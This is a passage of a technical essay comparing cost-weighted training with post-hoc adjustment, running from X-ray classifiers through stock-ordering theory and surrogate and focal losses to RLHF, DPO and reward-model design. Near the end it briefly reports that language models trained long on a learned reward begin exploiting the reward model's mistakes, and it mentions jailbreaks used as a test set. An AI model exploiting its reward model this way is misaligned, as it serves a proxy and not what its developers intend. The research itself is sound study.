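The first term measures information, and it falls only if the network gets better at telling patients apart. The second measures calibration, here meaning how far the outputs are from the best ones for the weighted loss. It is never negative, and changing each output to the best value for its group removes it without further learning.

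Suppose a group of patients has a true share of 0.05, and the weights are 99 and 1. The best output is then 0.84. The table shows what happens when a network's output is higher.

| Output | Weighted loss | Information part | Calibration part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 2.81 | 2.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.97 | 3.48 | 2.60 | 0.88 |

All three networks have learned the same thing about these patients. But an unweighted network that outputs 0.05, which converts to 0.84, has a loss 7.4% lower than that of a weighted network that outputs 0.92. This difference is slightly larger than the whole gap for pneumonia.

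However, ordinary overconfidence would not necessarily favour adjustment. If all the raw scores are made 1.5 times too large, the loss on these patients rises to 2.81 for the weighted network and to 3.76 for the unweighted network after conversion. Miscalibration explains the result only if it was worse in the weighted networks, which could happen if, for instance, they memorised the few heavily weighted images.

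Autor and colleagues describe a test for this in an appendix. It involves estimating the true frequencies behind a weighted network's outputs, applying the cost formula to them, and checking whether the results match the outputs. They call a network "loss-calibrated" if it passes. They do not report running the test on the networks in their experiments, so their figures don't show how much of the gap comes from information.

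The decision results don't show whether the weighted networks lost information either, because poor calibration alone can make a network give the wrong class the highest probability. A lower AUROC for pneumonia in the weighted networks would be better evidence of lost information.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could start with collapsed lung rather than pneumonia. The percentage gap between the methods was almost as large, and the validation set contains about 220 images of collapsed lung, enough to measure calibration reasonably well, compared with 27 of pneumonia. The engineers would train weighted and unweighted networks on the same images from the same starting parameters, and save each network after every epoch.

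They would then recalibrate both kinds of network in the same way. Using the validation images, they could fit one number that scales all the raw scores and one constant for each class, choosing the values that minimise the weighted loss. They would compute the weighted loss of the recalibrated outputs on the test images. Any remaining gap between the two kinds of network would mostly reflect a difference in how much information their outputs carry.

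Next, they would freeze the earlier layers of each network and train a new last layer using an unweighted loss. If the weighted network still did worse after they applied the cost formula, its learned features would be the cause.

A control with random weights would test whether noise causes the loss in performance. The engineers would give a weight of 99 to a random 2.4% of the training images, whatever their class, and 1 to the rest. The effective sample size would be the same as with the class weights for collapsed lung, but the best output for each patient would not change. Random weights probably add more noise than class weights, as in the logistic regression example. If the random weights still did less damage, noise could not be the main cause.

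| Explanation | Gap after recalibration | Gap with new last layers | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | remains | may shrink | random weights also do harm, and more training images reduce the gap |
| Fading weights | closes | closes | weighted outputs drift towards unweighted ones in later epochs |
| Damaged features | remains | remains | delaying the weights reduces the gap |
| Miscalibration | closes | closes | weighted outputs are wrong without drifting towards unweighted ones |

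If the features turned out to be damaged, the engineers could also check which patients the model had lost information about. With weights of 99 to 1, the reward for learning falls most among patients whose risk is well above the threshold of 0.01. If weaker incentives caused the damage, more information should therefore be lost about those patients than about patients near the threshold. There is no obvious reason why unstable training steps would produce that pattern.

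Autor and colleagues could do the recalibration step without training new networks if they kept the old networks or their outputs on the validation and test images.

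## When the model cannot fit the data

If a model can represent the true probabilities and learns them, weighting its loss leads to the same decisions as adjusting its outputs afterwards. The two views differ on misspecified models, which cannot represent those probabilities. Vinciotti and Hand argued that such a model should be accurate where its accuracy affects decisions. Researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, have since proved when training on the costs works better and when it works worse.

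### Ordering stock with a right and a wrong model

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of making decisions from data. The estimate-first method fits a probability distribution by maximum likelihood, which for a classifier means minimising cross-entropy, and then picks the decision with the lowest expected cost under that distribution. The integrated method chooses the parameters whose decisions would have had the lowest total cost on the past data.

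One test problem is a shop that has to order stock before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 5. Suppose daily demand for one product follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The order with the lowest average cost is then 3.97 units, which covers demand on five days out of six and costs an average of 1.50 a day. The shop doesn't know the mean, but it has sales records and a model that assumes a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation.

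If the model assumes the correct standard deviation, the estimate-first shop averages past demand and adds 0.97. The integrated shop chooses the order that would have cost least in the past, which uses the records less efficiently. In large samples, the variance of its order and its average extra cost are both 2.2 times those of the estimate-first shop.

Now suppose the model assumes a standard deviation of 5. The estimate-first shop still gets the mean right but adds 4.84, so it orders 7.84 units and pays 4.84 a day, however many records it collects. The integrated shop sets the mean to about −0.87. Demand can't be negative, but adding 4.84 to this mean gives the right order.

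The table shows the approximate extra cost per day, compared with the best order, for a shop with 100 days of records.

| Standard deviation the model assumes (true value 1) | Estimate first | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.017 |
| 1.1 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| 1.25 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 3.34 | 0.017 |

With 100 days of records, estimating first is better as long as the assumed standard deviation is within about 10% of the true one. With 10,000 days, it has to be within about 1%, because more data reduce the noise in both methods but do not correct a wrong model.

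### Which method wins

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the same reversal happens in a broad class of problems. They measure regret, the extra cost of a decision compared with the best possible one.

If the model can represent the truth, both methods' regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Estimating first has the lower regret in large samples, in the sense that its regret is never more likely than the integrated method's to exceed any given amount. The proof relies on the precision of maximum likelihood in large samples, which follows from the Cramér–Rao bound.

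If the model cannot represent the truth, each method's regret settles at a fixed level as the data grows, and the integrated method's level is never higher than that of estimating first. This is because, with unlimited data, the integrated method finds the parameters that lead to the lowest-cost decisions, while estimating first may find others. The integrated method's regret may still be above zero. For example, a shop that uses one parameter to set the orders for five products can't correct all five at once.

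Both theorems also hold when the decision depends on features, as a decision about an X-ray does. In simulations with five products and 10 to 50 observations, the ranking of the methods gradually reversed as the researchers made the model's standard deviations more wrong. They found the same reversal in an investment problem.

These theorems cover a correct model and a wrong one, but not the range between. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) points out this gap and studies models that are only slightly wrong. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues find that under misspecification the integrated method does better on each of the two largest terms of the regret. When the model is nearly correct, estimating first can still be better.

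Estimating first also has an advantage in problems such as choosing a delivery route, where the total cost is a sum of unknown quantities. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) prove in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that the regret from estimating first falls significantly faster as data accumulate than the regret from optimising decisions directly.

The pneumonia threshold shows why decisions can improve faster than predictions. If every estimated risk is wrong by at most 0.002, the doctor makes mistakes only about patients whose true risk is between 0.008 and 0.012. Each mistake costs at most 0.2 on average, because flagging and not flagging cost nearly the same for these patients. Halving the error halves both this range and the maximum average cost of a mistake, so the total cost falls to about a quarter.

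Training on the decisions themselves is also technically awkward, because their cost changes in jumps. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) review gradient-based and gradient-free ways to handle this, and test eleven methods on seven problems.

The theorems do not settle the argument about X-ray networks because they assume that a single set of parameters is best and that training comes very close to it, whereas many settings of a large network produce identical outputs. They also assume that decisions change smoothly with the parameters, which is true of an order quantity but not of a choice between flagging a patient and sending her home. Elmachtoub and colleagues also caution that a correct model may have too many parameters to estimate accurately from a small data set, in which case a simpler, wrong model may do better.

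The guarantee for wrong models applies to the integrated method, which minimises the cost of decisions. It doesn't extend to the weighted training that Autor and colleagues tested, because weighted cross-entropy minimises a surrogate for that cost.

### A surrogate that selects the wrong rule

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the target, such as the number of errors. Cross-entropy is consistent because it is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value, and those probabilities are enough to choose the right class. The definition assumes a search over every possible function, but engineers always train within a restricted set.

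Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients with a single measurement, the size of the white patch on the X-ray:

| Patients | Patch size | Pneumonia? |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0 | no |
| 450 | 1 | yes |
| 100 (with a metal implant) | 100 | no |

The model is logistic regression, so its raw score must be a straight-line function of the patch size. No rule of this form does better than flagging every patch larger than 0.5, which makes 100 errors, all on patients with implants.

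Minimizing cross-entropy gives a different rule. If the score rises with patch size steeply enough to separate 0 from 1 clearly, it becomes enormous at 100, and so does the loss on the implant patients. The loss is lowest when the score instead falls slightly as the patch grows. The model then outputs 0.502 for a patch of 0, 0.493 for a patch of 1 and 0.023 for an implant. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags all 450 healthy patients without a patch and misses all 450 cases of pneumonia.

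That is 900 errors instead of 100, but the cross-entropy is 0.635. This is lower than for any setting that puts patches of 0 and 1 on the correct sides of the cut-off, since those all have a cross-entropy above 0.693. Minimising the surrogate perfectly therefore still leads to more errors.

Neither side's remedy helps. Moving the cut-off after training can't bring the errors below 450, because the model ranks healthy patients above those with pneumonia. Class weights can't change that ranking, because the implant patients keep the slope negative whatever the weights are. Only a method that minimised errors directly, or a nonlinear model, would find the better rule. A model with a second cut-off for very large patches would make no errors.

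Ben-David and co-authors analysed this kind of failure in 2012. Two years earlier, Long and Servedio showed that random label noise can also make training on surrogate losses fail, even when a perfect rule is available. Suppose 300 patients are healthy with a patch of 0, 600 have pneumonia with a patch of 1, and 100 have pneumonia with a patch of 100. With correct labels, logistic regression perfectly separates the healthy patients from those with pneumonia.

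Suppose we now flip 10% of the labels in each group. A steep slope would make the loss very large on the ten wrongly labelled patients with the largest patches, so training flattens the slope. The outputs become 0.629, 0.633 and 0.916, and a cut-off of 0.5 flags all 300 healthy patients. Raising the cut-off to 0.631 would fix this, because the model still ranks the groups correctly. The noise has turned an easy problem into a misspecified one, because no straight-line score can produce the noisy labels' true probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

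### Focal loss

Some surrogates distort the probabilities even when the model can fit the data. Focal loss, which its designers introduced in 2017 for finding objects in pictures, reduces the weight of examples the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class, the loss is

focal loss = −(1−p)^γ · log p

With γ = 0, this is cross-entropy. With γ = 2, it is 1% of cross-entropy for an example at p = 0.9 and 81% for one at p = 0.1.

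Charoenphakdee and co-authors showed in 2021 that focal loss is not strictly proper. For a group of patients of whom 80% have pneumonia, the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is 0.21 if the model outputs the true probability of 0.8, but 0.13 if it outputs 0.63. The extra factor brings the loss on confident correct answers close to zero well before p reaches 1, so raising p further reduces the loss very little, while a confident wrong answer still adds a large loss.

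| True probability | Output that minimises focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 |

The outputs keep patients in the right order and stay on the right side of 0.5, so focal loss is consistent when both errors are equally bad. When one error is worse than the other, the threshold must be adjusted for the distortion. A doctor who applied the 0.01 threshold directly to these outputs would flag everyone with a true risk above about 3 in a million, whereas the correct cut-off for the outputs is 0.15.

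As with class weights, a formula undoes the distortion. With a(p) = (1−p)²/p − 2(1−p)·log p, the true probability behind an output p is

a(1−p) / (a(p) + a(1−p))

The formula works only if the network has reached the minimum of the loss. Networks that memorise their training images tend to be overconfident, and focal loss pulls outputs towards 0.5, so the two errors may partly cancel. Applying the formula would then restore the overconfidence.

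### Losses designed for class balance

The restricted set of models also matters for losses designed for rare classes. In *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) ask which surrogate losses are consistent with minimising the balanced error, the average of the error rates across classes.

Logit adjustment during training is consistent for the balanced error only if its strength, τ, is 1. A perfectly trained network picks the class with the largest q/π^τ, where q is the class's true probability and π is its share of the training data, but minimizing the balanced error requires picking the class with the largest q/π. Suppose a disease makes up 1% of the training data and a patient has a 2% chance of having it. With τ = 1, the disease scores 2 and "no disease" scores 0.99, so the network picks the disease. With τ = 0.5, the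 scores are 0.2 and 0.98, so it picks "no disease". Zhu and colleagues could still get better results with other values of τ, because consistency assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them.

Cortes and colleagues also show that τ = 1 can fail within a restricted set of models. They construct two classes that are mirror images of each other across a straight line, with one class seven times as common as the other, and allow only linear models of a fixed size. The mirror line is the best boundary for the balanced error. Class-weighted cross-entropy finds it because the weights make the two classes count equally, but the logit-adjusted loss selects a tilted line. No linear model can match the true probabilities in this example, and without weights the common class has more influence on which imperfect fit is selected. This is a simple case of Vinciotti and Hand's argument.

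The researchers propose two families of losses. Generalised logit-adjusted losses combine logit adjustment with a wider family of cross-entropies, and are consistent across that family if the model is unrestricted. Generalised class-aware losses weight each example by 1/π and divide the scores by a number for the example's class, by default the cube root of the number of images in that class. Their guarantees also cover bounded models, at least when the number dividing the scores is 1 for every class.

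The guarantees limit how far the balanced error can be from its best value, given how far the training loss is from its minimum, but they are weak for rare diseases. With two classes, a base rate of 0.003, and a model that can represent the true probabilities, the first family's bound guarantees a balanced error within 5 percentage points of the best only if the training loss is within 0.00000005 of its minimum. For the second family's bound, the loss must be within 0.000015. No engineer could confirm that a network had come that close in either case. The second figure is larger partly because the class weights make the loss itself larger.

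The experiments used a 32-layer network on image collections that the researchers had made unbalanced. The table gives the balanced error in percent, averaged over five runs, for collections whose most common class was 100 times as large as the rarest. In a "long tail" the class sizes shrink gradually, and in "two sizes" every class is either large or small.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, long tail | CIFAR-10, two sizes | CIFAR-100, long tail |
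|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2 | 36.6 | 61.5 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.8 | 62.2 |
| Focal loss | 27.0 | 36.0 | 61.2 |
| Logit-adjusted, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 27.0 | 56.2 |
| Generalised class-aware | 21.9 | 25.7 | 54.0 |
| Generalised logit-adjusted | 20.7 | 24.8 | 53.7 |

Class-weighted cross-entropy had a higher average error than plain cross-entropy in 11 of the 12 settings the researchers tried, even though they had not adjusted the plain networks' outputs. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs. By contrast, Autor and colleagues' weighted pneumonia networks at least beat the unadjusted ones. Weighting could have done worse here because its effect fades in networks that can separate their training data, as Byrd and Lipton described.

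The new losses clearly improve on weighting, but they improve less on ordinary logit adjustment. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the best new loss beats ordinary logit adjustment by 1.6 points, and each method's results vary by 0.6 to 0.8 points across runs.

The researchers also shrank the test classes in the same proportions as the training classes. Since CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, the rarest class would have a single test image, and its error rate could only be 0 or 100%. At their more extreme ratio of 1,000 to 1, some classes would have no test images.

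The comparison leaves out a plain network whose outputs are divided by the class shares after training. That adjustment takes almost no work, and without that baseline the results can't show that the costs of class imbalance have to be in the training loss.

### One right answer in many attempts

A language model can also get worse at its purpose while its training loss behaves as engineers expect. Language models train on cross-entropy as well, with the written answer as the label. Users sometimes let a model try a problem many times and keep any answer that passes a check, as when a computer verifies a proof. The measure that matters then is pass@N, the share of problems the model gets right at least once in N attempts.

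In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 12,000 mathematics problems. The model had to state the answer without any reasoning. The table gives its success on 500 other problems after each pass through the training data.

| Passes through the data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
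|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

As training continued, the model succeeded more often with a single attempt and less often with 256 or more attempts. The same pattern appeared in a model with 70 billion parameters.

One proposed explanation is overconfidence. Suppose one model always answers the first of two problems correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the second, so it solves half the problems however often it tries. Another model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so it will almost certainly solve both within 100 attempts. The first model does better with one attempt and the second does better with 100. A model that knew every answer would need only one attempt, so this conflict arises only because the model can't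 solve all the problems.

The changed loss rewards the model for finding the written answer at least once in N attempts. If p is the probability of that answer, the loss is

−log(1 − (1−p)^N)

Its slope is the slope of cross-entropy multiplied by a factor that shrinks as p grows. For N = 256, the factor is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and 0.03 at p = 0.02. Training therefore gives almost no weight to a problem once the model would probably solve it within 256 attempts. Focal loss similarly reduces the weight of examples the model is already confident about. The easiest problems seem to be the main source of the harm. Late in the first pass through the training data, further training on them already lowered success with 256 attempts.

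Models trained on the changed loss were less confident, and each did best when N in the loss was close to the number of attempts in the test. The gains were smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering:

| Passes through the data | Loss | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | changed (N = 64) | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
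| 3 | cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | changed (N = 64) | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | changed (N = 64) | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

An engineer could stop cross-entropy training after the third pass, so the fairest comparison for 64 attempts is 64.3% against 61.7%.

For formal proofs, the team applied the changed loss to each step. With about 4,000 attempts, the best setting raised the success rate from 55.6% to 56.5% on one collection of theorems and from 37.4% to 39.5% on another. Five models with different settings together proved 62.2% and 43.6%, compared with 57.0% and 39.5% for one cross-entropy model given five times as many attempts. Part of that gap may come from using five models rather than the loss, since five cross-entropy models with different random starting points would probably also find different proofs.

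### Whether adjustment could have rescued the model

If overconfidence is the only problem, engineers could correct it after training by raising the temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the model draws an answer. Suppose a problem has three candidate answers that are right with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An overconfident model ranks them correctly but draws them with probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005.

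| Probabilities of drawing each answer | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) | 59% | 67% |
| Calibrated (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 46% | 98% |
| Overconfident, then temperature 5 (0.56, 0.24, 0.20) | 43% | 99% |

Adjusting the temperature repairs the damage without retraining. An engineer could also stop sampling at random and have the model try different answers, from most to least probable. Three attempts would then always be enough, and the model's ranking of the answers would matter but its confidence wouldn't.

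When the answer is uncertain, low cross-entropy and success with one attempt are different targets. In the table, the calibrated model has the lowest cross-entropy, but the overconfident one does better with a single attempt. Chen and colleagues treat the two targets as equivalent on the training problems, which is reasonable because the model can eventually give every written answer in them a probability close to 1.

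Their main results are what we would expect if longer training only sharpened a fixed ranking of answers, because sharpening raises success with one attempt and lowers it with many. So they don't show that the model lost information about the less likely answers. Their main experiments compare losses, not different ways of drawing answers from the same trained model.

Raising the temperature is less likely to work for real answers than in this example. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, and a higher temperature makes unlikely choices more probable at every step, so a long proof may go wrong before it ends. There are also far more than three possible answers, and flattening the probabilities makes nonsensical ones more likely. The changed loss has an advantage if it teaches the model which alternatives are worth trying in the extra attempts. A direct test would take the cross-entropy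 model after its fourth pass, choose its best temperature on separate problems, and compare its results at that temperature with those of the model trained on the changed loss.

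## Whether similar failures occur when language models learn from human comparisons

The mathematics problems in Chen's experiments have one right answer, so success is easy to count. Most chatbot requests have no single right answer, so developers collect comparisons by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Autor and colleagues tested only classifiers and left interactive and sequential settings to future work, but they expect human objectives to interfere more with learning in complex tasks.

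### Fitting a reward model

Developers usually begin by training a reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and outputs a number, the reward. This is ordinary supervised learning. Each training example is a request with two answers, and the label records which one the person chose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

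The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the person's choice. It is the same cross-entropy that X-ray classifiers use, with the difference between two rewards in place of the raw score. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer's reward is lower by 2. When 80 out of 100 people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A's reward is higher by 1.39, which gives A a predicted probability of 80%.

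The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model's parameters to raise the average reward. A penalty keeps the language model's probabilities close to their starting values. The two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) credits the two-stage method to Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

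### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train a language model on comparisons with a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation, which also appears in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), has three steps:

1. For a given reward and penalty, the best possible language model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.
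2. Solving for the reward gives r = β·log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that request.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels.

The language model's own probabilities therefore take the place of the rewards:

DPO loss = −log σ(β·[log(new/starting) for the chosen answer − log(new/starting) for the rejected answer])

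Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if the probability of the chosen answer doubles and that of the rejected answer halves.

### When people want different things

Suppose 60% of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 3 from B and nothing from A. The average gain is 0.6 from A and 1.2 from B. If all users choose the answer that benefits them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, so training a language model on these rewards makes it more likely to give A.

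The training worked, since the reward model predicts exactly how many people choose A. But the comparisons record which answer each person prefers, not by how much. If the 40% gained only 1 from B, they would make the same choices, but A would then be the better answer on average. Adjusting the rewards cannot distinguish the two cases. The fault is in the labels, as it was when a hospital algorithm used medical costs to stand for health. In contrast, cost weights caused problems even when Autor and colleagues judged the networks by the same labels.

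*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator is and which criterion they applied. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

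With more than two answers, the loss does not simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average. This makes the ranking of two answers depend on what else people compared them with. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

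| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If all three pairs are equally common in the data, B gets the highest reward, although A beats both others in direct comparisons. The fitted rewards predict that B beats A about 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The model is misspecified because no set of three rewards can match all three percentages. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting that RLHF inherits. Here the third answer happens to move B to the top, which is better for the 60/40 users above, but it adds no information about how much they gain.

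Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if differences between people affect every answer in the same random way, the problem disappears and the rewards usually rank answers by their average value. But they prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Asking people how much each answer is worth and fitting those ratings by least squares would recover the averages, but they warn that this could give too much influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

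Their experiment used a public data set in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model did not receive information about which criterion applied to each comparison. The researchers then tested it on jailbreaks, requests written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

They also trained a model that assigns probabilities to a range of possible rewards for each answer. A helpful but dangerous answer should get a wide range. A cautious developer can then score each answer by a reward near the bottom of its range (the 1% quantile) instead of the average.

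| Reward model | Comparisons used | Scores the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single reward | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single reward | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of rewards, average score | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of rewards, cautious score | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from the same trained model. Changing only how the developer used its outputs cut the preference for harmful answers by more than half. This resembles adjustment after training, and it works because the model kept information about disagreement that a single reward leaves out. The harmlessness model preferred harmful answers even less often, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.

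A developer who knows that people disagree still has to choose whose benefit to maximise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats as an open question whether to maximise an average, train a separate model for each group or person, or seek a compromise that protects everybody.

### How far RLHF can fall short of the best average

The 60/40 example assumes that people never choose the answer that is worse for them. Occasional mistakes can help, because people make fewer of them when more is at stake. If each user in the example follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own gains as the rewards, 73% of the first group choose A and 95% of the second choose B. A then wins only 46% of comparisons, and B correctly gets the higher reward. If users are more decisive, so that the formula multiplies every gain by 3, A wins 57% and wrongly gets the higher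 reward.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this model of choice to calculate how bad the result can get. It defines the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β now measures how decisive people are.

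If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The square of this number is an upper limit for RLHF when no penalty holds the language model near its starting point.

| Decisiveness β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
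| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the lower limit uses a population whose comparisons don't show which answer is best. Suppose β = 5 and about 20% of users gain 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, while the remaining 80% gain 0.1 from every answer except the special one. Every answer then wins half of its comparisons, even though the special answer has an average value of 0.20 and the others only 0.08.

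The penalty can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and that DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their setting. Here is a version of their example with β = 5:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gain for 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average gain | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
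| Wins against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Suppose the starting model almost never writes C and the penalty keeps it that way, so training can only choose between A and B. On average, people value A more than six times as much as B, and A wins 71% of their direct comparisons. But if C appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as A or B, the reward model mostly learns how each does against C. B does slightly better against C because a few people like B a lot, so the reward model gives B the higher reward and the language model learns to write B.

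This example supports Vinciotti and Hand's side of the argument about costs. A single reward per answer cannot fit all the comparisons, and the training loss makes the rewards accurate where data are plentiful rather than where the language model has to choose. Weighting the three pairs equally in the loss would put A ahead. Adjusting the finished rewards could not do this without going back to the comparisons.

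Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't assign rewards, avoids this problem. It looks for a language model whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model the penalty allows. The method's distortion never exceeds the lower limit in the table.

These are worst cases, and the researchers did not measure how far real chatbots fall short. They also did not determine how bad RLHF with a penalty can be when the answers people compare appear in the same proportions as in the starting model's output. The example works only when those proportions are very different.

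### Accurate reward models that slow training down

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can make the second stage of RLHF extremely slow.

Suppose a language model has one raw score for each possible answer. The slope of the average reward with respect to an answer's score is

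probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a language model gives a good answer and a bad one with probability 0.5 each. If their rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, the slope for the good answer is 0.2. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, the slope is only 0.005, even though the ranking is just as accurate. Putting all rewards on a common scale doesn't necessarily help, because a reward model may give very different rewards to answers the language model rarely writes and nearly the same reward to the ones it usually writes.

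Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the rewards over the language model's own answers. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

In their main experiment, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgments are expensive, so they used the scores of an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five new reward models on comparisons labelled by this true reward, using different mixtures of answers from the language model and from UltraFeedback, a public data set. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The table shows three of the five new models and both versions of the true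 reward, all normalised to the same scale.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
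| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward.

After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the increase, at 0.94. These figures illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it, because they come from only seven rewards, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow.

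Of the failures in RLHF and DPO, this one is most like the cost-weight failure. In both cases, training directly on the objective gave a worse result by that objective than training on something else, possibly because the objective has too little slope where the model needs to learn. The main difference is that the advantage of an inaccurate reward is temporary, whereas weighted training stayed behind for pneumonia at every epoch. Razin and colleagues found that with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may even fall, because the language model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

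Accuracy matters more when developers use the reward model only to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so compressing the rewards would not change which one is kept.

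In a second experiment, the team used four public reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, and found that the best reward model also depends on the language model. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increases in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) extends this theory by dividing a reward model's errors into harmful, harmless and helpful ones. An error that ranks answers in the wrong order can still help training, and one that leaves the order intact can slow it down. The paper proposes measures of accuracy that account for how harmful each error is.

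### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

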